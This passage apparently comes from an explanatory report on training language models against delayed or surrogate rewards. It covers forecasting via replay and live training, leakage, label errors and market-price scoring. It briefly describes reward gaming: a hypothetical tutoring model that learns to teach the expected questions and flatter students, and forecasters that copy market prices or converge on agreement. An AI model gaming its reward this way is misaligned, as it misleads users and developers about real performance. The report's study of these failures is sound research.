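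In the first week, adding more listeners makes the estimate of the average first-week response more precise, but it leaves uncertainty about what those listeners will do in the second month. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure how much the partial records reduce uncertainty about the final reward, a quantity called *mutual information*. They prove that expected regret falls when mutual information is high, even before any 60-day result is complete. When the partial records provide no information about the final reward, their regret bound reduces to a standard one for delayed feedback.

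In an A/B test on Spotify's recommendation system, which serves hundreds of millions of people, the method significantly outperformed a version that ignored partial results. Spotify now uses it in production. Unlike the surrogate index, the method doesn't assume that early measurements capture the whole outcome, and complete results eventually correct its mistakes about each show. But it assumes that early listening relates to later listening in the same way for new podcasts as for earlier ones. If producers learned to make gripping first episodes of otherwise dull shows, its initial estimates for those shows would be too optimistic until later data corrected them.

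### What online platforms have found

Other online companies have the same problem on a larger scale. A platform with more than 10 million monthly users typically runs at least 10,000 experiments a year, most of them far too short to measure the long-term outcomes it cares about. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) reports the conclusions of a one-day workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities discussed how well early results had predicted late ones.

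Most participants said that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. Netflix compared launch decisions at two weeks and two months for 200 tests, and the decisions agreed in 95% of the tests. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they had found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

The Netflix figure is reassuring for routine decisions, but two months isn't a very long wait, and agreement is easy to achieve if most tests end the same way. If Netflix rejected 90% of changes at two months, a rule that rejected every change would match the later decision 90% of the time. Sigerson and colleagues themselves say that systematic public evidence on long-run effects is scarce.

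Effects often change in size even when they keep their sign. Pinterest found that notification badges initially raised daily use by 7%, but the gain later fell to 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of adverts could more than double between two months and a year. A company weighing a benefit against a drawback can therefore make the wrong decision even when the early result has the right sign.

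Reversals are more common in tests that change signals of content quality, tests in games that push hard for immediate revenue, and pricing tests in which the time between booking and use distorts early results. The table gives three examples involving content quality or relevance.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality signals, including its clickbait signal, from the ranking for a random group of users | After one month, activity was higher on most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions | After two years, activity was lower |
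| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in a comparison group |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | After a year, time spent was higher |

An internal Facebook document from 2019 describes the early result of the clickbait test. A company that judged that test after one month would have removed the filter, and one that judged the YouTube test after three weeks would have restored the trashy videos. Both early measurements favoured worse content because people clicked on it or watched it before they grew tired of it.

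The participants thought that, for most tests, it was hard to do better than an *autosurrogate*, which is an early measurement of the same metric the company wants to improve. For example, to forecast an effect on daily users in six months, a company uses the effect on daily users this week. Autosurrogates do badly when the outcome is rare, such as a holiday booking, or when a company can raise revenue now in ways that drive customers away later. The participants were wary of complicated indices, partly because managers lose trust in a number when nobody can explain why it moved.

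They also preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments, where the changes in early measurements came from a treatment and not from differences between users. But this takes at least as many long experiments as there are measurements in the index, and few companies have enough. In small experiments, if one group happens to include more enthusiastic users, its early and late results will both be high even when the treatment did nothing, so the two will appear to be linked. Analysts can avoid this by splitting each experiment in two and comparing early results from one half with late results from the other.

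### Can a surrogate become a training target?

The platform evidence mostly comes from tests of changes that people designed for ordinary reasons. Training a model on a surrogate differs because it selects for whatever raises the surrogate, including changes no team would have proposed.

The rarity of reversals gives limited reassurance, because searching more changes makes it more likely that one of them will be selected. Suppose 1% of changes exploit the surrogate and harm the late outcome. Early gains average 0 for ordinary changes and 4 for exploitative ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A team that tries one change at random has a 1% chance of picking an exploitative one. If it tries four and keeps the one with the largest early gain, the chance is at most about 4%. But a system that searches 1,000 changes will almost always select an exploitative one, because the largest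 early gain averages about 3.2 among the 990 ordinary changes and about 5.5 among the ten exploitative ones.

This is another instance of Goodhart's law, in which the stability assumption fails. Sigerson and colleagues describe a possible case where, in past experiments, people who were active after 7 days were often active after 60. A company could raise the 7-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days. More people would open the app on the day activity is measured, but there would be no reason to expect them to stay longer. An index fitted to the earlier experiments would still predict better retention.

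Some direct evidence supports optimising a surrogate. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to learn a policy for choosing which customers to target, with 18-month revenue as the late outcome. Policies trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months didn't detectably improve on the existing approach. The index policy did about as well as one trained on the actual 18-month revenue, although Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison had low statistical power. *Impatient Bandits* also optimises a prediction successfully, at a much larger scale.

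But in both cases, the system could only choose from a limited set of actions. Spotify's algorithm can recommend podcasts, but it can't write one to produce the rewarded listening pattern. A language model writes its own answers, so it has far more ways to produce a good early measurement without the late result. If a developer trained a tutoring model on an index of next-week test scores and student ratings, the model could learn to teach the expected questions and praise every attempt, even if past tutors had rarely done either.

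Past data may show few signs of this problem, because companies usually stop experiments with very bad early results and often adopt changes with very good ones. Long experiments therefore tend to cover moderate effects, and a heavily optimised system is likely to produce early results outside that range.

Decrouez and colleagues see an advantage in using the same forecast to set prices and to judge the results, because the algorithm then optimises exactly what the company measures. But if the forecast overvalues unsold winter coats, the algorithm will hold back too many, and the evaluation will count that as a success. The mistake would show up only in the profits from selling the coats.

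A surrogate's success with human-designed changes is reasonable evidence that it can help choose among a few similar options, but much weaker evidence that it will work as a training target. To justify using it in training, a developer would have to optimise a model against it, give that model to a random group of users and compare their late outcomes with those of a control group. If the outcome takes 60 days to measure, the developer could repeat this test about six times a year and refit the surrogate each time. The first results for a five-year outcome would probably arrive long after the developer had replaced the model.

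## How can a model be trained on forecasts that take weeks to resolve?

A forecasting question doesn't need a surrogate reward, because it eventually resolves and gives a score that is hard to dispute. Developers have found two ways to avoid most of the wait. In *replay*, they ask the model about past events it hasn't seen, hide everything published after the forecast date, and score the answer immediately because they already know the outcome. In *live training*, the model forecasts only future events that should resolve within about a day.

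Replay is possible because a language model's knowledge stops at its *knowledge cutoff*, the date of the latest material in its training data. If a model's cutoff is March 2026, its training data doesn't include the inflation figures that BLS published that summer. Once those figures are out, the developer can train the model to forecast them and score each forecast immediately, without the 24-day wait.

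### Replay step by step

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, describe a complete replay run. They work for Lightning Rod Labs, the company whose platform generated the questions. Their procedure has five steps:

1. They choose a date *t* and freeze a collection of news articles at that date, leaving out any article with a missing or ambiguous date.
2. From those articles alone, they generate a yes-or-no question about an event that should settle after *t*.
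3. A separate language model, the *resolver*, reads later news and decides whether the event happened. They discard questions that it can't settle with high confidence.
4. The model in training sees only information from before *t*. It makes four attempts at the question, each ending in a probability.
5. Each attempt gets a reward, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely.

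The reward is the *log score*:

$$y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, but it punishes confident mistakes more heavily. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 50% loses 0.69 and one who gave it 1% loses 4.6. An event given a probability of zero would cost an infinite amount, so Turtel and colleagues kept all forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

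The resolver (Gemini 2.5 Flash) is never given the forecasts and doesn't change during training, so the model being trained can't raise its reward by writing persuasively, as it could with an analyst's ratings.

The training set had 5,120 questions, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025 and resolution windows from a few days to several weeks. One pass through the set takes 160 batches of 32 questions, and no batch had to wait for an outcome.

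Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and tested it on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with forecast dates from February 2025 onwards. Training reduced its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. Without this training, a version of Qwen3 with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211, and the median of seven forecasts from the 32B model scored 0.239. Training also improved calibration, reducing the average gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often the events happened from 0.22 to 0.10.

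The untrained model was a weak baseline, since answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. A better baseline would give every question the same probability, equal to the share of such questions that usually resolve "yes", but Turtel and colleagues don't report one. In another set of Metaculus questions from early 2025, 18.8% resolved "yes", so a constant forecast of 18.8% would score about 0.153 on that set. The two sets may have had different rates, so this doesn't prove that the trained model lacked skill. But some of its improvement could have come from learning that most proposed events don't happen.

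### Replay with other questions and rewards

Turtel had already tried replay in 2025 with other colleagues. According to *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 110,000 resolved events from Polymarket, a prediction market, using the Brier score as the reward.

A model with bad reasoning can still often answer a yes-or-no question correctly. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, therefore trained mainly on questions that need a name or a place, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. One language model wrote three candidate questions from each of about 248,000 news articles. Another checked them, picked the best from each article and removed hints about the answer. This left 52,183 of the initial 745,000 questions.

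The model gives an answer and a probability $q$ that the answer is right. With an adapted Brier score, it earns $1-(1-q)^2$ if it is right and $-q^2$ if it is wrong. A model that correctly believes its best guess has a probability $p$ of being right does best by reporting $q = p$, and its expected reward is then

$$p(2p-p^2) - (1-p)p^2 = p^2$$

If the best guess on a hard question has a probability $p$ of only 5% of being correct, the expected reward with honest confidence is $p^2$, or 0.0025, so the model gains almost nothing by looking for a good guess. Models trained on this reward answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added one point for a correct answer, which raises the expected reward to $p^2 + p$, or 0.0525. The extra point doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence $q$, so honest confidence is still best. With this change,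 "Unknown" answers fell to about 4% and accuracy improved.

The final model, OpenForecaster, has 8 billion parameters. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model about 15 times its size.

*Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Thinking Machines, March 2026) describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions asking whether an event would happen by a given date. Mantic's research agents gathered evidence for each question once, before training, and the model made eight forecasts from it. The reward was the Brier score, which Mantic found more stable than the log score, possibly because the Brier score is bounded.

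Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on a Metaculus scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Always forecasting 18.8% would have scored 22.3, so the model had learned much more than how often events happen. Without the research and Mantic's forecasting tools, training added 3 points instead of 7.

The test may have been somewhat easy, because the training questions came from August 2024 to December 2025 and the test questions from the second quarter of 2025. Some of the training evidence could describe events that happened after the test questions were asked. For example, a model that learned in training that a ceasefire held through the autumn would have an advantage on a question about whether it would survive June. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by using only test questions dated after their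 training data.

### One outcome, several forecast dates

A forecaster can return to an open question as news arrives, and the same outcome can score every forecast. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 1,028 Polymarket events, each forecast at several dates, for a total of 3,965 tasks. At each date, the model searched a news archive that ended on that day, read articles, could run calculations, and gave a probability for each possible outcome. It made 16 attempts at each task.

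The same outcome can be used to score forecasts made on different dates, even if the correct forecast changes between them. In early March, the evidence might support a 40% chance of a rate cut, and two weeks later it might support 75%. If the cut happens, the earlier forecast of 40% scores poorly, but over many similar questions a proper scoring rule gives the best average score to forecasting 40% when the evidence supports 40%.

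Ye and colleagues split the model's shortfall at each date into two parts. Let $q$ be the probabilities that the whole archive supports, $q^H$ the ones supported by the articles the model found, and $p$ the ones it reported. With the Brier score, the average shortfall is

$$E\left[\lVert q-q^H\rVert^2 + \lVert q^H-p\rVert^2\right]$$

The first term measures how much the model lost by missing evidence, and the second measures how much it lost by misjudging the evidence it had. Earlier replay runs supplied the evidence in advance, so they could train only how the model judged it.

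The starting model was GLM-4.5-Air, an open Chinese model. On 230 later Polymarket events, training reduced its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the share of events where its top choice was right from 41.6% to 50.5%. On FutureX, another benchmark, its Brier score fell from 0.612 to 0.528. These scores aren't comparable with those in *Future-as-Label*, because Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors for every possible outcome. On this scale, giving every outcome equal probability scored 0.771 on the Polymarket events. The trained model's forecasts were still worse than the market's, by about 0.40 in log score per forecast.

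To find out where the gains came from, Ye and colleagues gave the articles found by the old and new models to the same readers. The new model's articles improved a reader's Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016. When both models read the same articles, the new model's Brier score was better by about 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from judging evidence better, though the model had also learned to search better.

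Training at one date per event produced a score of 0.668, against 0.626 with several dates. The advantage was largest for early forecasts.

| Time until the question settled | Brier improvement from training at several dates |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 days | 0.017 |
| 3 to 7 days | 0.035 |
| 7 to 14 days | 0.051 |
| More than 14 days | 0.072 |

This comparison doesn't isolate the value of using several dates per event, because the version with several dates also had almost four times as many different tasks. Separate events are harder to find than additional dates for the same event, but a run on 3,965 separate events, with one date each, might have done better still, since it would have had 3,965 outcomes to learn from instead of 1,028.

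Ye and colleagues also let the model keep a notebook between dates, but the results were slightly worse than when it started afresh each time. They suggest the notebook didn't help because training rewarded each date separately, so the model got no credit for a note that improved a later forecast.

### Why dividing by the standard deviation distorts probabilities

DeepSeek's formula for the advantage subtracts the group's average reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Turtel, Chandak, Mantic and Ye all left out the division. Dividing does little harm when an answer is either right or wrong, but it can teach a forecaster to report the wrong probabilities.

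In this example, an event has a true probability of 70%, and four attempts forecast 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The table gives each attempt's advantage under the Brier score, calculated using only subtraction in the first three results columns.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average advantage | Average after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
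| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

With subtraction alone, the honest forecast of 70% has the highest average advantage, but after the division, the 90% forecast does. The rewards vary much more when the event doesn't happen (a standard deviation of 0.168) than when it does (0.057). Dividing by these standard deviations makes both cases count about equally, which removes most of the extra penalty for overconfidence.

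Ye and colleagues prove that, for large groups, the division makes training aim at a different probability for each outcome $k$:

$$\tilde{q}_k \propto \frac{q_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $q_k$ is the probability that the evidence supports and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the attempts' scores if outcome $k$ occurs. (This leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero.) For a large group spread evenly over the four forecasts in the table, the target would be about 87% instead of 70%. The target also moves as the model's forecasts change, and in other cases the division can make a model underconfident.

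When Ye and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with and without the division, the division steadily worsened both the Brier and log scores. The models still usually ranked the outcomes in the same order, so accuracy (how often the top choice was right) hardly changed, and a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

### Training on tomorrow's events

Han and colleagues use only questions about events that haven't happened yet. Their system collects possible questions from 72 websites, removes unsuitable ones, and keeps 500 that cover a range of subjects. A typical question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range on a certain day.

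At 20:00 each evening, the system releases questions that should settle the next day. The model must search the web at least once before giving a probability. It makes four attempts at each question, and the system stores each one in full, including the searches and the pages they returned. The next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates a Brier reward for each stored attempt and updates the model.

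Stored attempts are necessary because if the model repeated yesterday's searches after the results were online, it could find the answers. These attempts come from a slightly older policy, but a one-day delay keeps the difference small. Longer resolution windows would mean fewer training rounds and older attempts.

The researchers trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They saved a version each evening and later tested them all on the same set of next-day questions. Accuracy generally rose from version to version, and calibration error gradually fell. In a four-day trial with the smallest model, releasing more questions per day generally led to better results.

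They also compared the first and last versions on a harder mix of question types, after using another model to select relatively easy examples. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before training | After eight days |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 13.6 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.0 | 52.1 |

The 3B model's gain is weak evidence of better forecasting, because the untrained version scored zero mostly by failing to follow the required answer format. The strongest model got slightly worse. The test covered a single day, and the benchmark includes at most five two-option questions a day, so one answer could change the score on those questions by 20 points. The results are evidence that a daily loop can work, but they don't establish how much forecasting skill it adds.

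Live training also produces data slowly. On an average evening, the system discarded about 36% of the questions because it couldn't find their outcomes, which left roughly 1,290 scored attempts a day. At that rate, it would take more than 11 years to collect as many attempts as DeepSeek used in its reasoning run. A developer could release more questions, but many would depend on the same day's news.

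### Why an old outcome can score a new forecast

The proof in *ALPHABET* assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on the forecasting policy. This independence makes it possible to replay resolved questions. For example, BLS would have published the same inflation figure whether a model forecast 2% or 4%. In the reward $S(p, Y)$, the forecast $p$ varies but the outcome $Y$ stays the same, so one recorded outcome can score any number of attempts by any later model. Replay also avoids training on old attempts, because the current model can answer the question again.

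Replay fails when the model's output changes what happens, because history records only the outcome of the action that somebody took. If a patient took one drug and recovered, a developer can use that record to score a forecast of whether the patient would recover on that drug. The record doesn't show what would have happened on a different drug, so the developer can't use it to score a recommendation to take one. Similarly, a developer can use past data to score a forecast of inflation after a central bank raised interest rates, but not a recommendation that the bank should have left them unchanged.

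The developer could look for similar patients who took the other drug, but doctors may have given it to sicker patients. Estimating its effect then requires assumptions like those behind the surrogate index. A randomised trial would avoid those assumptions, but the developer would again have to wait for outcomes.

Some forecasts also affect their own outcomes. If customers read a trusted model's forecast that their bank will probably fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Replay can still score the model's forecasts about past bank failures correctly, because nobody in the past read them. But replay doesn't train the model on the effects its forecasts would have if people read them.

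### Leakage

*Leakage* occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. Even a small amount can ruin a comparison. If a model's Brier score is normally 0.20 and the answer leaks on one question in 20, its average score falls to about 0.19. In the earlier example, it took 1,764 independent questions to reliably detect a difference of that size.

Restricting a search engine to old pages doesn't keep out all later information. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to dates before 2020. One result explained how the Electoral College works, which is relevant to that search only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Search results can therefore reveal later events even when the articles don't mention them. Publishers also update old articles without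 changing the date.

Chandak and Ye therefore used stored copies of news articles. Chandak and colleagues also excluded articles from the last month before each question settled, partly because newspapers sometimes report an event late. Excluding these articles better protects against leakage, but the model then trains without the most recent evidence a real forecaster would have.

The question itself can also reveal the answer. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the exact words of the answer, even though they had instructed the question writer to avoid this. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. After the researchers removed these leaks, training on the same number of questions improved its forecasting. Training on 10,000 questions that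 had passed all their quality checks produced better results than training on the 30,000.

A subtler leak comes from choosing questions with knowledge of what happened later. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that shuts down. In 2024, people could have asked many questions about its performance in 2025, but a system that writes questions from 2025 news will find few articles about it. A company that appears in the questions has therefore probably survived. A model could learn to treat a question about a company as a sign that the company will do well, which would not help with questions written before the outcome is known.

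*Future-as-Label* reduces this risk by writing questions only from articles published before the forecast date. But it then drops questions that the resolver can't settle confidently, and those may be disproportionately about events that didn't happen or that newspapers stopped covering.

A model's training data may also contain the answers. Alibaba hasn't published a knowledge cutoff for Qwen3, and Chandak and colleagues report that the models give inconsistent dates when asked, most often October 2023 or June 2024. The researchers could be sure only that the training data contained nothing from after the models' release in April 2025, so they started their test in May. *Future-as-Label* also used Qwen3 but started its test in February, so the training data might have included a few of the answers. The untrained model scored almost the same as answering 50% to everything, which suggests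 that it had memorized very little.

### Wrong and missing outcomes

Resolver mistakes can distort a forecaster's probabilities even if they are completely random. Turtel and colleagues describe these mistakes as noise that the model can't exploit. But if the resolver records the wrong outcome with probability $e$, the model learns to forecast the recorded outcome, which is "yes" with probability

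$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

If 5% of outcome labels are wrong, an event with a true probability of 90% produces an average training target of 86%, and one with a true probability of 2% produces a target of 6.8%. More training data wouldn't correct this. The distortion is small for most questions, but it matters for rare events. In the 2% example, the model would learn to forecast more than three times the true probability.

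Real resolvers probably also make more mistakes in one direction than the other, because a resolver that finds no report of an event may record that it didn't happen. If the resolver misses 10% of the events that did happen, the model learns to give a 45% probability to events whose true probability is 50%. Developers can estimate these errors by having people check a random sample of outcomes, including some that the resolver recorded with low confidence.

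Discarding unresolved questions causes a different error. Some of the questions that Han and colleagues discarded concerned postponed or cancelled events. Suppose parliament schedules 100 votes, of which 60 pass on the planned day, 20 fail and 20 are postponed. A scheduled vote then has a 60% chance of passing on the planned day. If the developer discards the postponed votes, 60 of the remaining 80 pass, so the model learns to answer 75%. Waiting another day reduced the share of unresolved questions from about 36% to 20%, but a longer wait delays feedback. The developer could instead state in advance that a postponed vote counts as "no".

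### How much unseen past is left?

Each new model usually has a later knowledge cutoff, which leaves fewer past events that it hasn't seen and can practice forecasting. Chandak and colleagues warn that any fixed set of forecasting questions therefore loses value. A newer model may remember the answers, so developers have to keep generating questions from recent news.

Questions with long windows run out first, because both the forecast date and the outcome must fall after the cutoff. If $M$ days have passed since the cutoff, a question with a window of $L$ days can have only $M - L$ different forecast dates. With 120 unseen days, a developer can use 119 forecast dates for next-day questions, 96 for the 24-day inflation forecast, 30 for questions with a 90-day window, and none for questions that take longer than four months.

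Starting from an older model gives the developer more past events that the model has not seen. The GLM-4.5-Air model in *ALPHABET* came out in July 2025, which left seven months of events for training and another three for testing. The drawback was that the model was more than a year old when the work appeared in October 2026. For five-year questions, the developer would need a model with a training-data cutoff no later than 2021, which would be much weaker than current models.

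Keeping only the long questions that have already settled would bring back the bias from the bankruptcy example, where the failures settled first. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if the developer could already have confirmed every possible answer. This removes the bias but excludes every question whose deadline hasn't passed.

Replay and live training both favour questions that settle quickly, such as those about weather, sports results, scheduled announcements and market prices, and include few about slow changes in industries or institutions. The training rewards the model for knowing how much usually changes in a few days or weeks. Predicting no change is usually right for a question like "Will this happen by next Friday?", but it is often a poor forecast over five years.

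## Can a forecast be scored before its question resolves?

Replay needs questions that have already resolved, so it can't score a forecast about 2029. Suppose that in November 2026 a model gives a 30% chance that the United States will enter a recession by November 2029. The answer may be three years away, but a developer can score the forecast this week by comparing it with a market price or other people's forecasts, checking whether it contradicts the model's other answers, or grading the reasoning. The developer can also ask the model again next week and compare the two answers.

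### Market prices as labels

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. People usually read a price of 30 cents as a 30% probability. A developer can wait a week, note the new price $m$, and reward the model's forecast $q$ with $-(q-m)^2$. Like a value function, the price is a prediction used in place of a result that isn't known yet. A later crowd forecast, such as one from Metaculus, can replace the price.

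This reward is highest when the model reports the price it expects. If prices are right on average, the expected price is also the honest probability, and the price is a much less noisy label than a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose events have a true probability of 70%, and a developer wants to tell a forecaster who says 70% from one who says 60%. The expected difference in their Brier scores is 0.01. When forecasts are scored against outcomes, that difference has a standard deviation of about 0.092 per question, so the developer needs about 660 independent questions for the usual 80% power. When they are scored against prices with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the standard deviation of the difference is only 0.01, and eight questions are enough. But if traders wrongly price these events at 60%, the worse forecaster earns the higher reward, and adding questions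 makes that result more certain.

Market prices are often good labels for questions that resolve quickly. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with the market on 126 Polymarket questions from one week. The market's prices had a Brier score of 0.134, compared with 0.147 for the best model (lower is better).

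What a model learns from prices is less clear. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest came closer to the market's probabilities than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same questions. That result measures agreement with traders, so it doesn't show that the small model predicted events better.

*Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster* (2026) describes how a developer trained first on Polymarket prices and then on outcomes. Training on prices was easier to keep stable and quickly improved forecasts on heavily traded questions, but the gains carried over poorly to other kinds of question. The developer suspects that heavily traded questions attract so much online commentary that the model learned to look up other people's forecasts instead of making its own. After the switch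 to outcomes, a trained version of DeepSeek V3.1 beat much larger closed models on 100 Metaculus questions from spring 2026. However, the search tools also became much better at about the same time, and the developer kept changing the training questions, so it is impossible to say how much of the gain came from the new reward.

The easiest way to game a price reward is to copy today's price, because next week's will probably be close to it. A developer can hide the price from the model, but hiding every article that quotes it is harder. In a market with few traders, a model that could place bets might also move the price towards its own forecast.

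Market prices also exist only for questions that people want to trade. *OpenForecaster*, a post by the developers of the forecasting model of the same name, gives this as one reason not to rely on market questions. It reports that 81% of the questions in ProphetArena, a benchmark drawn from the exchange Kalshi, are about sport.

### Why a three-year price can stay wrong

The price of a long-dated contract can be wrong without giving anyone a profitable reason to correct it. Suppose everyone knows that an event can't happen in the next three years, but the "yes" contract trades at 11 cents. A trader can bet against it by paying 89 cents for a "no" contract and collecting a dollar in three years, a return of about 4% a year. If government bonds also return 4%, the trader gains nothing by making the bet. The price can therefore stay near 11 cents, and a model that trains on it will learn to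 give an impossible event an 11% chance.

The same thing happens at other probabilities. Let $p$ be the true probability and $D$ the value today of a certain dollar on the settlement date. Buying "yes" is worthwhile only if the price is below $Dp$, and buying "no" only if it is above $1-D(1-p)$. Nobody gains by correcting a price in the range

$$Dp \;\le\; \text{price} \;\le\; Dp + (1-D)$$

The range is $1-D$ wide, which is 0.3 percentage points for a contract that settles in a month, 3.8 for one year, 11.1 for three years and 32.4 for ten. A three-year contract on an event with a true probability of 50% could trade anywhere from 44 to 56 cents. A developer can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because the price could be at any point in the range. The calculation leaves out trading fees, which widen the range. It also assumes traders hold their contracts until they settle. Some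 will bet on an earlier correction, but they need another trader to buy from them at a better price.

Some exchanges pay interest on money tied up in open positions. If the exchange pays the same 4% as the bond, waiting costs nothing and the range disappears. If it pays 3%, traders give up about 1% a year, and the three-year range shrinks to about 3 points. The exchange may pay interest only on some contracts or change the rate before they settle, so a developer using long-dated prices has to check each contract's terms.

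### Paying forecasters to agree

Many questions that take a long time to resolve have no market, but a developer can still compare several forecasters' answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding people for answers that nobody can check. The simplest rewards two people when their answers match, which encourages them to guess what most people would say. For example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph will do better to write "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the species.

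In *reciprocal scoring*, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, the organiser divides forecasters at random into groups and pays each group according to how close its median forecast is to another group's. A median is usually more accurate than a single person's forecast. If forecasters expect the other group to be honest and its median to be close to the truth, their best way to match it is to work on the question and report what they believe.

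Lehmann describes a trial by Karger and colleagues with 1,284 people and ten forecasting tasks. One group had no incentive to be accurate, and another was paid under a proper scoring rule. The organisers told a third group that it would earn the most by predicting the answers of "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. This group's forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of the group without an incentive.

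However, the superforecasters were also scored on outcomes, so they had a separate reason to be right. The trial therefore provides little evidence about two groups whose only target is each other's forecasts. Lehmann considers the evidence for this family of methods too sparse and weak to recommend them yet. One problem is that people often can't understand how their answers affect their pay. That matters less in RL, which can increase a reward even if the model couldn't explain it. But RL could also find easy ways to agree. For example, two models trained to match each other might both learn to answer 50% every time.

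Scoring forecasters on agreement can also discourage them from revealing evidence that could correct a shared mistake. Suppose a forecaster has evidence that puts the chance of a recession at 60%, but expects the other group, which hasn't seen it, to answer 35%. If the organiser scores individuals by squared distance from that answer, the penalty is 0.0625 for reporting 60% and zero for reporting 35%. Under the Brier score, which compares forecasts with the actual outcome, the forecaster would expect a penalty 0.0625 higher for reporting 35% than for reporting 60%.

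### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to solve this problem by having people forecast one after another. Each forecaster sees all the earlier answers. After each answer, the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the last answer replaces the outcome. If the previous forecast was $q_{t-1}$, the new one is $q_t$ and the last one is $r$, the new forecaster earns

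$$r\log\frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}} + (1-r)\log\frac{1-q_t}{1-q_{t-1}}$$

If a forecaster raises the estimate from 40% to 60% and the last answer is 70%, the payment is 0.4 × log(1.5), or about 0.16. If the last answer is 30%, the forecaster loses the same amount.

Forecasters have an incentive to be honest because the last forecaster has more information than anyone before. If everyone is honest, a person who believes 60% should expect the last forecast to average 60%, so reporting 60% gives the best expected payment. But someone near the end could gain by exaggerating, because this can pull the last forecaster towards certainty, and confident agreement pays more than uncertain agreement. The method therefore pays the last $k$ forecasters a flat fee. Everyone else is at least $k$ places from the end, so new evidence dilutes their influence on the last forecast.

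The necessary $k$ depends on how much each forecaster knows. Suppose each one has an independent clue that points to the right answer 90% of the time. Srinivasan and colleagues' bound then guarantees that 11 later forecasters will keep this distortion below one percentage point. The bound requires 45 forecasters if the clues are right 70% of the time, and 149 if they are right 60% of the time. Clues about a distant recession are likely to be weak, so the method may need many forecasters for the questions where it would be most useful.

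Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. If everyone repeats the opening number, nobody earns anything, so that strategy pays less than honesty. They leave experiments to future work. The larger problem is the assumption that the clues are independent once the outcome is known. Fifty people who have read the same mistaken report don't have fifty independent clues, and neither would fifty copies of one language model if a developer filled the market with them. The copies could all report honestly, converge on an error from their shared training data, and earn money for moving the estimate towards it.

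### Contradictions between forecasts

A single forecaster's answers can also contradict one another. A model might give a 60% chance of a recession by November 2029 and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of no recession by then. If a trader sold two contracts at those prices, each paying $1 if its outcome happened, the trader would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 either way. An *arbitrage violation* is a set of forecasts that would allow a guaranteed profit like this.

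Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn the size of the profit into a score. They treat the forecasts as opening prices in an automated market. A trader who moves a contract's price from $a$ to $b$ earns $\log(b/a)$ if the event happens and $\log\frac{1-b}{1-a}$ if it doesn't. Let $f$ be the forecast for an event and $g$ the forecast for its opposite. The trader chooses new prices that add up to 100% and give the same profit either way, which is

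$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{f(1-g)} + \sqrt{(1-f)g}\right)$$

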